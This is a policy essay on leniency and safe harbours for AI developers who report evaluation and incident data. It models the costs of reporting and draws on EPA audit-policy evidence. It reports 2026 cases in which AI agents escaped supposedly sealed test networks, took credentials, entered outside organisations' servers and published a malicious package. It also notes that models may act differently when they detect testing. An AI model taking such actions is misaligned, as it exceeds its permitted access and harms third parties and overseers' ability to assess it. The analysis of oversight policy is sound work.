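# Enforcement discretion and safe harbours for voluntary sharing of AI evaluation and incident data

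## What regulators offer, what developers share, and why developers hold back

Regulators learn much of what they know about a company's failures from the company itself. To learn more, a regulator can agree to waive or reduce penalties for what a company reveals when it shares test results or reports an incident. This relief goes by several names, including enforcement discretion and safe harbour. Aviation and environmental agencies have made such agreements for decades. In AI, the idea gained support in 2026, when systems built by OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers (the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models) broke into other organisations' computers, and a White House task force recommended relief for those who report.

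Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on its own. The test is meant to run on a network sealed off from the internet. Some days later, an engineer reads the logs and finds that the network was connected to the internet, and that the agent used the connection to enter an unrelated company's server and copy some records. Neither the company nor any regulator knows, and the developer has to decide whether to tell anyone.

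Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models in July 2026 and found six in which a model had reached the internet and entered outside organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected. The tests were hacking exercises, and Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything, although the earliest intrusions dated from April.

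A developer in this position may be free to keep quiet. The broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that no broad US law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Narrower rules require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. If the copied records hold no such information and the sums are small, the developer can probably choose whether to disclose, unless one of the few mandatory AI reporting laws applies.

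### Who could act on a report

The US federal agency most likely to take an interest is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. According to National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed*, poor containment of an agent could count as unfair if the harm was foreseeable, and public assurances that overstated the safeguards could count as deceptive. The FTC would need no new statute to pursue either theory. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The Securities and Exchange Commission could separately ask whether a listed developer had told its investors what it should have, and when.

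Criminal law is harder to apply. The main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly enter a computer without authorisation, and this developer told nobody to break in. Two former Justice Department lawyers disagreed about the risk of prosecution in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). Kiran Raj thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intent to the company. Michael Zweiback thought prosecutors had statutes they could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of it. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who build models in order to commit crimes, which would exclude this developer. But his remark isn't binding, and the Justice Department has since set up a group to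 write guidance on prosecuting AI-related conduct, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reported. Prosecution looks unlikely for an honest accident, but it is the risk a company's lawyers would least want to take.

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, and a federal agency's leniency does not bind them. Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until an outside group had approved its safety measures, and California's subpoenaed the company, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*. Later in October, eight attorneys general jointly sued OpenAI, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

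The company whose server the agent entered would most likely sue for negligence, which means showing that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* points to California's Assembly Bill 316, under which a developer cannot escape liability by blaming the technology itself. The injured company's customers might also sue if their data leaked, and so might shareholders if the breach lowered a company's value. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face said it had no plans to sue, but a California nonprofit sued OpenAI over the same intrusion under the state's unfair competition law.

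If the server belongs to somebody abroad, a foreign government or regulator may also get involved. OpenAI discovered in August 2026 that one of its agents had got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to the delay and to how OpenAI had notified the government, and said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). No American agency could have offered OpenAI protection from an Australian inquiry or criminal charges there.

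### Two kinds of data

The developer in the example holds two kinds of information that a regulator would like to have. The first is evaluation data, which covers the results of tests of what a system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. This includes the agent's score on the hacking exercise and the developer's account of how it ran the exercise. The second is incident data, which records events in which an AI system caused harm or did something nobody had authorised, such as the log of the agent's visit to the real server.

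Evaluation data come early, so a regulator who sees that a model can break into networks can ask about safeguards before the public gets the model. But a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic conceded in its share prospectus that possible awareness of testing "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*).

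This objection mostly doesn't apply to incidents, although in Anthropic's three cases the models spent much of their time believing that the real servers were part of the exercise. Incidents can also reveal routes to harm that test designers would be unlikely to anticipate. In one of the three cases, Claude wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python code, to trick a fictional company. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm whose scanner installs new packages automatically, and Claude obtained that firm's credentials without knowing that the firm existed.

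Anthropic later rebuilt the incident as a simulation and ran two newer models through it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model had, but still at rates the company found concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to real systems. A regulator would need the follow-up tests to judge whether the newer models had the same fault, and the incident report would give it more reason to think the tested scenario was realistic.

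*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national hub to collect AI incident reports from many developers. It argues that public incident databases rely mainly on press coverage and so probably hold a small fraction of all incidents. An agency with a fuller record could notice patterns and issue standards or warnings before the harm spread.

Such a record could consist largely of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. If an engineer had cut off the agent in the example after it found the open connection but before it contacted anyone, the network fault would have been the same and the lesson nearly the same, but nobody would have been harmed. Safety specialists value near misses because they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported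 safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Whether AI has similar ratios is unknown. If it does, a regulator who hears only about disasters is working from a very small sample. Wei and Heim also find agreement in the safety literature that those who report their own near misses should not be punished. Near misses should be the easiest reports to protect, since nobody has an injury to sue over, but the lack of an injury also makes them the easiest to keep quiet about.

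### Why developers hold back

OpenAI and other firms often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only once independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Any offer of legal relief assumes that developers hold back because they fear legal consequences, and that fear has a solid basis. Investigators and plaintiffs would learn from a developer's report that an intrusion had happened, and roughly how. The report would also make the next case harder to defend, because negligence depends on what a company could foresee, and a developer that has reported one escape from a test network can hardly call another unforeseeable. Evaluation data carry the same risk, because a test result showing that an agent is good at breaking into servers is evidence that the developer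 knew about that ability.

A developer also cannot easily estimate how much it stands to lose. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic told investors that the law on AI agents was unsettled, that claims could be significant and unpredictable, and that the liability caps in its contracts might not hold.

Using such information in court does benefit the people harmed. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, observes that victims often cannot bring a claim because they cannot show, or do not realise, that an AI system caused the harm. Disclosure by developers would help them. Wei and Heim describe the same conflict in reporting systems. A regulator may want to learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them,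 but few systems manage both, because the prospect of a fine deters companies from reporting failures that others could learn from.

Still, legal fear does not explain everything. Anthropic published its three incidents without any promise of leniency. The FTC had taken early steps in its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, so the disclosure cannot have triggered the investigation. OpenAI said it was late in telling Australia because it was checking the facts. It has also said that the industry lacks a standard for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. (Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions.) OpenAI is explaining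 its own lateness, so these explanations deserve some suspicion. But both OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. That would be odd if legal risk were the main obstacle to reporting. Wei and Heim add that commercial rivalry makes developers reluctant to share technical details, however the law treats them. Legal relief would remove one obstacle among several, and a standard form and a deadline might have done as much to reduce some of the delays of 2026.

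### What the regulator could offer

"Relief" is the general term for what a regulator gives a developer in exchange for data. Developers can rely on some forms of relief more than others.

Enforcement discretion is an agency's choice not to act on a breach of law it could pursue. For example, the FTC might read a developer's report, conclude that the developer's containment was poor enough to break the law, and close the file anyway. The law stays in force, and the agency can still pursue the next developer for the same lapse. Agencies routinely make such choices without announcing them, but to encourage reports, an agency has to say beforehand when it will be lenient.

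In a no-action letter, the agency's staff tell the developer that they do not intend to act against the intrusion it has described to them. The letter covers only what the developer described, so if the AI agent turns out to have also entered a second company's server, the developer has no assurance about that intrusion.

A waiver formally releases a named party from a named legal requirement for a set period. It would do little about an intrusion that has already happened. But if a rule required government approval before every hacking test, the agency could waive that requirement for this developer for a year, provided the developer sent in all the results.

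A safe harbour is a rule, usually in a statute, that protects a party from a stated legal consequence if it meets stated conditions. For example, Congress might provide that a developer owes no civil penalty if it reports an intrusion within three days and helps the injured company repair its systems. The developer could read the conditions before deciding whether to report, and would not have to rely on an official's goodwill. Congress could also protect the developer from private lawsuits, which an agency cannot do merely by choosing not to enforce the law. A statute might instead contain a use restriction, which bars anyone from using the reported information for certain purposes, such as penalties or lawsuits. Because this protects only the reported information, an agency that learned of the intrusion from the injured company could still act against the developer.

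The more a form of relief protects developers, the more it takes from others, and such relief has met open resistance. Some commenters to NTIA doubted that developers should have a safe harbour for harms connected with their systems. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed the "liability exemption" he said AI companies were asking for.

"Safe harbour" in AI policy can also mean a promise that protects outside researchers who test AI systems. Under the framework described in Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, for example, companies agree not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith. Such promises do not protect a company that reports its own failure to a regulator.

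Three questions remain. The first is whether a regulator should offer relief at all, since the developer might have reported anyway and leniency might make it careless. The second is what data relief would bring in, and how closely the reported incidents would resemble those that stay hidden. The third is how the regulator should set the conditions for relief and check that the developer has met them, when the developer may hold the only complete copy of the logs.

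## When leniency makes a developer report, and what it does to care

In the hacking example, only the developer knows that its agent entered an unrelated company's server. If its managers think only about money, they will compare the cost of reporting with the likely cost of keeping quiet. An offer of relief has to change that comparison, and it may also change how hard the developer tries to prevent the next intrusion.

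### What silence and reporting cost

Let F be the penalty that a regulator would impose if it found out about the intrusion on its own, and E the developer's other losses in that case, mainly lawsuits and departing customers. If p is the chance that somebody finds out, silence costs the developer p(F + E) on average. A report costs r + D, where r is the penalty after a self-report and D covers the lawsuits and departing customers that follow it. The developer reports if

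r + D ≤ p(F + E).

Suppose that F is $1 million, that p is 0.3, and that the other losses are $5 million whether the developer reports the incident or the regulator discovers it (so E and D are both 5). Silence then has an expected cost of 0.3 × $6 million, or $1.8 million. Reporting costs $5 million even if the regulator waives the whole penalty, so the developer keeps quiet. To make reporting worthwhile through money alone, the regulator would have to waive the penalty and also pay the developer $3.2 million. With the waiver but no payment, p would have to rise to 5/6, or the penalty for hiding an incident would have to rise to nearly $12 million.

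These figures are illustrative, and p is the hardest to guess. The companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed its models' intrusions, which suggests that p is low. But outside researchers exposed some other break-ins, and employees can leak information. Still, 5/6 would be hard to reach for any regulator that doesn't read the logs itself.

Relief that covers lawsuits changes the result. Suppose Congress barred plaintiffs from using the report in court and D fell to $1 million. D would not fall to zero because some customers would still leave and the injured company could still sue using evidence it gathered itself. The table shows the developer's choice under different kinds of relief, with amounts in millions of dollars.

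| Relief | Cost of silence | Cost of a report | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 6 | Silence |
| Full waiver of the penalty | 1.8 | 5 | Silence |
| Use restriction, full penalty | 1.8 | 2 | Silence |
| Use restriction, penalty of 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Report (just) |
| Use restriction, full waiver | 1.8 | 1 | Report |

With the use restriction and a full waiver, reporting pays whenever p is at least 1/6. Most of the change comes from the use restriction, but only because lawsuits and lost customers cost five times as much as the penalty in this example. If the penalty were $5 million and the other losses $1 million, silence would still cost $1.8 million, and waiving the penalty alone would be enough. The original figures are probably closer to the truth for an AI agent's intrusion, given how many parties besides the regulator could act on a report.

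Penalties can still matter a lot in other fields. In the early 1990s the brewer Coors reviewed its own ethanol emissions and told Colorado's regulators about violations they would never have found. The state sought more than $1 million in fines. With p close to zero and r above $1 million, Coors would have saved money by not reporting them.

### How far to cut the penalty

The use restriction and the full waiver together get the developer to report, but they also lower what it can expect an intrusion to cost, from $1.8 million to $1 million. Suppose that a proper check of the test network would cost $150,000 and lower the chance of an intrusion by ten percentage points. Before, the check would have saved the developer $180,000 on average, more than it cost, but now it would save only $100,000, so the developer skips it. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care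 when they bear less of the cost of carelessness.

A smaller cut avoids the problem. If the regulator charges self-reporters $800,000, reporting costs the developer $1.8 million in total. It is no worse off for reporting, and the network check is still worth paying for.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the general argument. In the model, people choose whether to do something that benefits them and harms others. An authority examines a random share of the population and fines the guilty, but anyone who confesses pays a smaller fine and escapes examination. The smaller fine equals the full fine multiplied by the chance of examination. The same people break the rule as would without the option to confess, since the expected fine is the same, but all of them confess, and the authority saves the cost of examining them. If 200 of 1,000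 firms break a rule, and the authority would have examined 30% of all firms at $10,000 each, the confessions spare it 60 examinations, or $600,000.

The result also holds for accidents, where a firm decides how much to spend on precautions and reports only if harm occurs. Kaplow and Shavell leave out lawsuits and lost customers, so their reduced penalty is pF, or $300,000 in the example. With those losses included, it is p(F + E) − D, or $800,000.

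In this model a full waiver is a mistake. If the penalty for confessing is lower than the expected penalty for staying silent, the authority could examine fewer people, still receive every confession, and save money. But it can't stop examining people altogether, because silence would then carry no penalty and nobody would pay even a small fine to confess. An AI regulator that offered relief but stopped investigating would have the same problem.

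Kaplow and Shavell also see an advantage in confession because it replaces the risk of a penalty with a fixed sum, and cautious people will pay a little extra for that certainty. An AI developer might not get this advantage, because a report could set off lawsuits of unpredictable cost. A cautious developer might therefore prefer to stay silent and risk being caught. A use restriction would help partly by making D easier to predict.

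In the model, everybody who breaks the rule confesses, but in real life many people don't. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the penalty reduction is often too small, that some people underestimate the risk or don't know they have broken a rule, and that others know their chances of being caught are unusually low. The last problem is hard for a regulator to solve because no single reduced penalty suits every developer. With D at $1 million and a penalty of $800,000, a developer that puts p at 0.3 reports, while one that puts it at 0.2 keeps quiet because silence costs it only $1.2 million. A full waiver would persuade the second developer to report. It would also save the first developer $800,000 on a report it would have made anyway, giving it a reason to spend less on prevention.

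Tying the reduction to timing partly solves this problem. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the reduction should be large for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence and small once the case is nearly complete. In the example, a developer that reports while p is still 0.2 would accept a penalty of up to $200,000. Once the injured company has found strange entries in its own logs and p has risen to 1/3, the developer would report even if it faced the full $1 million penalty. A regulator can't observe p directly, but it can see whether an investigation has begun or the victim has complained.

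### Clean-up and the cost of looking

Kaplow and Shavell value a report mainly because it saves enforcement costs. When an AI agent has broken into a company's systems, the report may be more valuable for what the developer does next, such as telling the company which credentials the agent took so that it can replace them before somebody else uses them.

Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added clean-up to the theory. Firms that report always clean up, whereas silent firms pay for an expensive clean-up only if the authorities catch them. Suppose an intrusion does $6 million of harm to others if the developer keeps quiet, but $2 million if it warns them promptly. If the probability of discovery, p, is 0.3 and discovery comes early enough to help, an intrusion by a silent developer does $4.8 million of harm on average. Leniency that persuaded silent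 developers to report could therefore more than double the number of intrusions before it left the public worse off.

That is a strong argument for getting the report, but it doesn't by itself justify a full waiver. In the example, a penalty of $800,000 secures the same clean-up without any extra intrusions. A deeper cut makes sense if it leads developers to report when they would otherwise have stayed silent, or to report sooner when the harm is growing. But Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, notes that Innes recognised that cutting the penalty below the expected cost of being caught can reduce the care firms take in the first place.

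In the case discussed so far, the developer knew about the intrusion from the start. Usually a company has to search for intrusions, as Anthropic did, and it may decide not to review its logs if it expects only trouble from doing so. The review also leaves a written record that an investigator could later demand. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, point out that a regulator therefore has to offer a little more than Kaplow and Shavell's reduction, so that the firm's gain from reporting covers the cost of the search.

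The extra amount can be large. Suppose a log review costs $100,000 and has a one in four chance of finding an intrusion. The review pays for itself only if a report saves the developer at least $400,000 compared with silence, so the penalty has to fall from $800,000 to $400,000. An intrusion then costs the developer $1.4 million. The network check, which saves a tenth of that, is no longer quite worth its $150,000 cost, so in this example the lower penalty leads to more searching but less prevention.

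### Why silence does not give a developer away

There is an older argument that disclosure needs no reward. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of it in 1981. Suppose ten AI developers have safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score. Each knows its score and can prove it, and customers know that every developer has one. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer is average, at 5.5, so those scoring 6 or more do better by publishing. Customers then know that the silent developers score 5 or less, 3 on average, so those scoring 4 and 5 publish too. The same reasoning leads the developer scoring 3 to publish, and then the one scoring 2. Only the developer scoring 1 stays silent, and customers can infer its score.

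The argument partly holds for evaluation data. Customers know that frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities, so they can reasonably wonder why a company has left out a result that its rivals publish. But developers choose which tests to run, and outsiders often can't tell whether a developer withheld a bad result or never ran the test.

The argument usually fails for incidents, because customers can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding an intrusion or had none. Suppose they think that one silent developer in five is hiding an intrusion, and that a known intrusion costs a developer $5 million in business. Their suspicion then costs each silent developer a fifth of that, or $1 million. A developer that had an intrusion would rather stay silent and lose $1 million than disclose it and lose $5 million. Developers that had none would like to distinguish themselves,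 but they have no simple way to prove that nothing happened.

If independent inspectors had access to every developer's logs, a company with no incidents could publish a verified count of zero, and the others would again be under pressure to disclose theirs. Without some such check, a regulator that wants incident reports has to reward or require them.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, treat a voluntary disclosure as a signal that a company is policing itself seriously. Such a signal separates good companies from bad ones only if the bad ones find it too risky to imitate. Admitting a violation is riskier than signing a code of conduct, so it should tell a regulator more. As leniency reduces that risk, careless companies can disclose as well, and the regulator learns less about a company from the fact that it came forward. The report itself may still be just as useful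 for fixing the fault it describes.

### What made companies disclose to the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tested these ideas on a large scale since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, EPA waives all or 75% of the punitive penalty for companies that disclose and correct violations under its conditions, but can still collect whatever they saved by breaking the rules.

Fear of detection seems to drive disclosure. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose if the government had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer attention. Stafford found a similar pattern among about 631,000 facilities that handled hazardous waste, of which 325 disclosed a violation in 2001. Facilities that had not been inspected in the previous five years were significantly less likely to disclose than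 those that had. Large producers of waste, which faced more inspections, were about seven times as likely to disclose as a typical facility. Some of that difference may be because large producers had more violations to report, since Stafford could not observe undetected violations.

Larger rewards also increased disclosure, though from a very low base. A typical facility had a 0.02% chance of disclosing in 2001, and a state law granting immunity from civil penalties added roughly another 0.02 percentage points. State "privilege" laws, which keep a company's audit documents out of legal proceedings, had no detectable effect. This is a reason not to assume that a use restriction will be enough to make companies come forward. A use restriction might still matter more for AI, because privilege didn't reduce the penalty for the violation itself, and companies may worry more about lawsuits over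 an AI intrusion than over a typical environmental violation.

Overall, only 0.05% of hazardous waste facilities disclosed a violation in 2001. Inspectors found violations at about 1% of all facilities, though they visited only 3%. The inequality may explain why so few disclosed. If p in the AI example were 0.03, the expected cost of silence would be $180,000, and a developer would not report even with a full waiver and D cut to $1 million.

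### Whether companies that disclosed then behaved better

A company might improve after disclosing because it has started to look for problems, or it might relax because it has learned that the penalties are mild. Toffel and Short studied this at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, measuring performance by abnormal events that released toxic pollution. On average, facilities that committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer such events. The improvement was strong among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of improvement among those with poor records.

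In the published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) report that companies that disclosed improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and conclude that regulators had been right to ease off. This counts against the simplest version of the moral hazard objection, in which leniency makes every company that uses it more careless. It doesn't show that leniency caused the improvement, because the companies volunteered, and managers who were already tightening their controls may have been the most willing to disclose. The earlier finding about clean records is consistent with that explanation.

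Such studies also cannot detect one possible form of moral hazard. A lenient policy may weaken care at every company that knows it could disclose later, including companies that never have anything to disclose. Researchers have to compare places with different laws to detect that effect.

Guerrero and Innes studied American states, which adopted different protections at different times. They followed toxic emissions from 93 industries across all 50 states between 1989 and 2003, with 22,408 observations, and controlled for fixed differences between industries and states and for changes common to every state. Complete immunity from penalties raised emissions by 11.7% of the average in their basic model, and by 4.5% in a model where each year's emissions could depend on the previous year's. Privilege for audit documents lowered emissions by 15.7% and 8.1% in the same two models. Laws that reduced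 penalties without abolishing them, and imposed stricter conditions, also tended to lower emissions, although those estimates were less reliable.

This is the best evidence that moral hazard is real, and it fits the theory well. Companies that faced no penalty for violations they reported took less care to avoid them, while a partial reduction in the penalty left companies with a reason to be careful. The privilege result is also encouraging for a use restriction. Privilege seems to have made companies more willing to look for problems, which they could fix without telling anyone, though it may not have made them disclose more. The published article, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), again found that privilege tended to reduce pollution by encouraging companies to audit themselves.

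The estimates of each law's separate effect rest on few examples, though. Twenty states had both immunity and privilege laws, four had only privilege, and two had only immunity. If the two effects simply add up, a state that adopted both laws would have ended with emissions about 4% lower than under neither. Immunity may have weakened a package that still reduced emissions overall.

Laboratory experiments by the economists Murphy and Stranlund suggest when leniency does harm. When participants could find out for free whether they had broken the rules, a well-chosen fine could bring in many disclosures without making environmental quality worse. When they had to pay to find out, policies that brought in many disclosures did make it worse. AI developers are closer to the second case, since somebody has to search the logs. The discount that paid for the log review in the earlier example had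 the same effect, because it also made the network check no longer worth its cost.

A regulator can offer leniency and still limit the damage it does to care. It can keep part of the penalty and, as EPA does, make companies hand over whatever they saved by breaking the rules. A developer that skipped the $150,000 network check would then owe $150,000 on top of any penalty, so it could not profit by skipping the check and confessing later. The developer should also pay for the clean-up. These charges make reporting more expensive, so the regulator has to reduce the penalty enough that developers still have a reason to report.

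### What happens to inspections after a report

Companies that disclose may also face fewer inspections, though no policy promises this. Stafford estimated how a disclosure in 2001 changed a facility's chance of an inspection in 2002, using a statistical model that tried to account for facilities being more likely to disclose when they expect an inspection. For a typical facility, the chance fell from 1.87% to 0.04%. Across all facilities, a disclosure cut it by about four-fifths on average. Only 325 facilities disclosed, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The result was weaker for large waste producers alone, but in the same direction.

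This could be a sensible use of time for a regulator with few inspectors, but it could also encourage cheating. Stafford warns that a company might disclose something minor to distract inspectors, then commit a more serious violation during the "enforcement holiday" that follows. If a first report cut an AI developer's p from 0.3 to 0.06, hiding a second intrusion would cost only $360,000 on average. Even with the use restriction and a full waiver, the developer would have little reason to report the second intrusion, and less reason to prevent it.

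How worrying this is depends on which companies are inspected less. Toffel and Short's 2008 paper found that regulators eased off at facilities with clean records but made no significant change at those with poor records, which were the ones that did not improve. Stafford, by contrast, found a much larger drop in absolute terms at facilities with recent violations. The chance of inspection fell from 15.33% to 0.08% at a typical facility with a recent violation, and from 1.57% to 0.12% at one with a clean record. The first study covered air pollution and the second hazardous waste, and inspectors in the two programmes may simply have behaved differently. An AI regulator would do better to keep checking a developer after its first report, at least until it has seen whether the developer fixed the fault, even though that makes the first report slightly less attractive.

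## The legal forms of protection and what each leaves exposed

The calculations in the hacking example assumed that every promise of relief would be kept. Whether a developer can rely on such a promise depends on who made it and who else has to honour it.

The table lists the main forms of relief, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of relief | Who grants it | Who has to respect it | How it can end |
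|---|---|---|---|
| Announced enforcement discretion | An agency | That agency, while the policy lasts | The agency changes its policy |
| Reduced penalty | An agency, usually in a signed settlement | That agency | The company breaks its side of the deal |
| Use restriction or evidentiary privilege | Usually Congress | The agencies and courts that the statute covers | Repeal or expiry |
| Public-records exemption | Congress | Agencies that receive requests for the report | Repeal or expiry |
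| Antitrust exemption | Congress | Antitrust enforcers and private antitrust plaintiffs | Repeal or expiry |
| Statutory immunity | Congress | Anyone who could otherwise bring the claim in an American court | Repeal or expiry |

### A promise not to enforce

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the leading American case on enforcement discretion, the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. Death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas had argued that the drugs the states planned to inject were not approved for that use, and had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to step in, but the FDA refused. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh whether anyone broke the law, whether it would win and whether its staff have more urgent work, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess that decision. So if the FTC read the developer's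 report and closed the file, the injured company could not normally get a court to reopen it.

Congress can override the presumption with a statute that tells an agency when it must act. The Court also left open what should happen if an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its duties. The FDA ran into this kind of trouble after it told e-cigarette makers in 2017 that they could keep selling their existing products until 2022 before applying for the review the law required. Paediatricians and health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland struck the policy down, finding that the FDA had in effect rewritten the statute.

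An AI regulator would be close to that line if it announced that no developer who sends in its logs will ever face a case over poor containment. It would be legally safer to say that a prompt report would count heavily in the developer's favour, but to decide each case separately. That promise is vaguer, though, and less useful to a developer deciding whether to report. Some very generous policies may survive because nobody can challenge them. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that two states objecting to lenient federal immigration policies had no standing to demand more arrests.

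An agency can end even a lawful policy when it chooses, and it can usually withdraw guidance without consulting the public. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says the withdrawal has left AI developers less certain about what they may discuss with each other. The federal government also has five years to seek most civil penalties, so an administration that took office in January 2029 could still seek penalties for an intrusion from the summer of 2026.

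Courts sometimes protect a company that broke a rule because officials had told it the conduct was lawful. That defence would not help the developer here, because its lapse came before anyone promised it anything. It could argue only that the government had induced it to confess, and courts are reluctant to hold the government to informal assurances.

The promise also doesn't bind other agencies or governments, or displace state law. The gap between federal leniency and state enforcement may widen, because a Republican administration still runs the federal agencies while Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any steps agencies take on their own to carry out the White House task force's November 2026 recommendation will have the same limits.

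### A lawsuit no agency can call off

Private plaintiffs are the hardest group for an agency to control. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

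If the FTC had promised not to act against any of the five companies, the suit would still go ahead, because the plaintiffs don't need the FTC's permission to sue under state law. The promise might not weaken their case either. California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue over business practices that violate some other law, often including laws that only the government could enforce directly. Enforcement discretion leaves the other law in force, so the plaintiffs can still point to the violation. A valid waiver could remove that argument, because a company doesn't violate a requirement that the government has released it from, but the plaintiffs could still argue that the practice was unfair.

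To sue under the California statute, the nonprofits have to show that they themselves lost money or property, and a judge may well be reluctant to halt a whole line of research. The statute offers private plaintiffs injunctions and the return of money, but not damages. Even so, a waived penalty is no defence against an injunction, and a court-ordered halt could cost a frontier developer far more than any fine.

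A rule protecting confidential reports would not keep the leaders' warnings out of court, because those warnings were public. The companies could not have avoided every such statement, since a company that sells shares to the public has to describe the material risks of its business, as Anthropic did in its prospectus. A lawyer who reads the complaint may still advise clients to write down as little as possible about what their models could do, and that advice would make voluntary reports less frequent and less frank.

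### A signed deal for a smaller penalty

An agency can offer leniency through a signed agreement. The developer reports, accepts a reduced penalty and gets the agency's promise that the matter is closed. This is firmer than a general policy because the agency has made a deal with a named company and received something in return.

An agency can offer to reduce a penalty only if it has the power to impose one. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can impose an order, commonly for 20 years, and seek penalties if the company later breaks it. The FTC could therefore offer a developer a lighter order, or no order at all. The $1 million penalty in the hacking example would have to come from a regulator with stronger powers, or from a state.

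A company may have to fight for years to keep the protection of a leniency agreement. The shipping company Stolt-Nielsen confessed to taking part in a price-fixing cartel and signed such an agreement with the Justice Department in January 2003. The department revoked it in 2004, alleging that the company had continued to take part in the cartel after discovering it, and an appeals court refused to stop prosecutors from seeking an indictment. In 2007, after the company had fought for more than three years, a trial judge found that it had complied with the agreement and dismissed the indictment.

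This kind of leniency did not protect a company from lawsuits by the cartel's customers, who could seek three times their losses. Congress limited that liability in 2004. A company that has leniency and helps the plaintiffs by giving them inside evidence now owes only the actual losses on its own sales, while the other cartel members still face triple damages on all of the cartel's sales.

Something similar could work for AI. Congress could bar punitive damages against a developer that reports quickly and shares its logs with the injured company, while still letting that company recover its actual losses. The developer's liability would be more predictable, but it would still have to pay for the harm, so it would keep most of its reason to check the test network.

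### Limits on using or releasing the report

An agency can promise not to use a report against the developer, but only legislation can reliably keep the report out of cases brought by others.

A use restriction protects a developer much more if it also covers what investigators find with the report's help. Suppose the report names the server and date of an intrusion, and the FTC then demands the developer's logs for that day. If the restriction covers only the report, the FTC can use the logs. If it also covers evidence derived from the report, the FTC has to show that it learned of the intrusion some other way, perhaps from the injured company. Developers will want the broader version, but under it a developer expecting an investigation could hurry to report everything and then argue that all the evidence against it came from the report.

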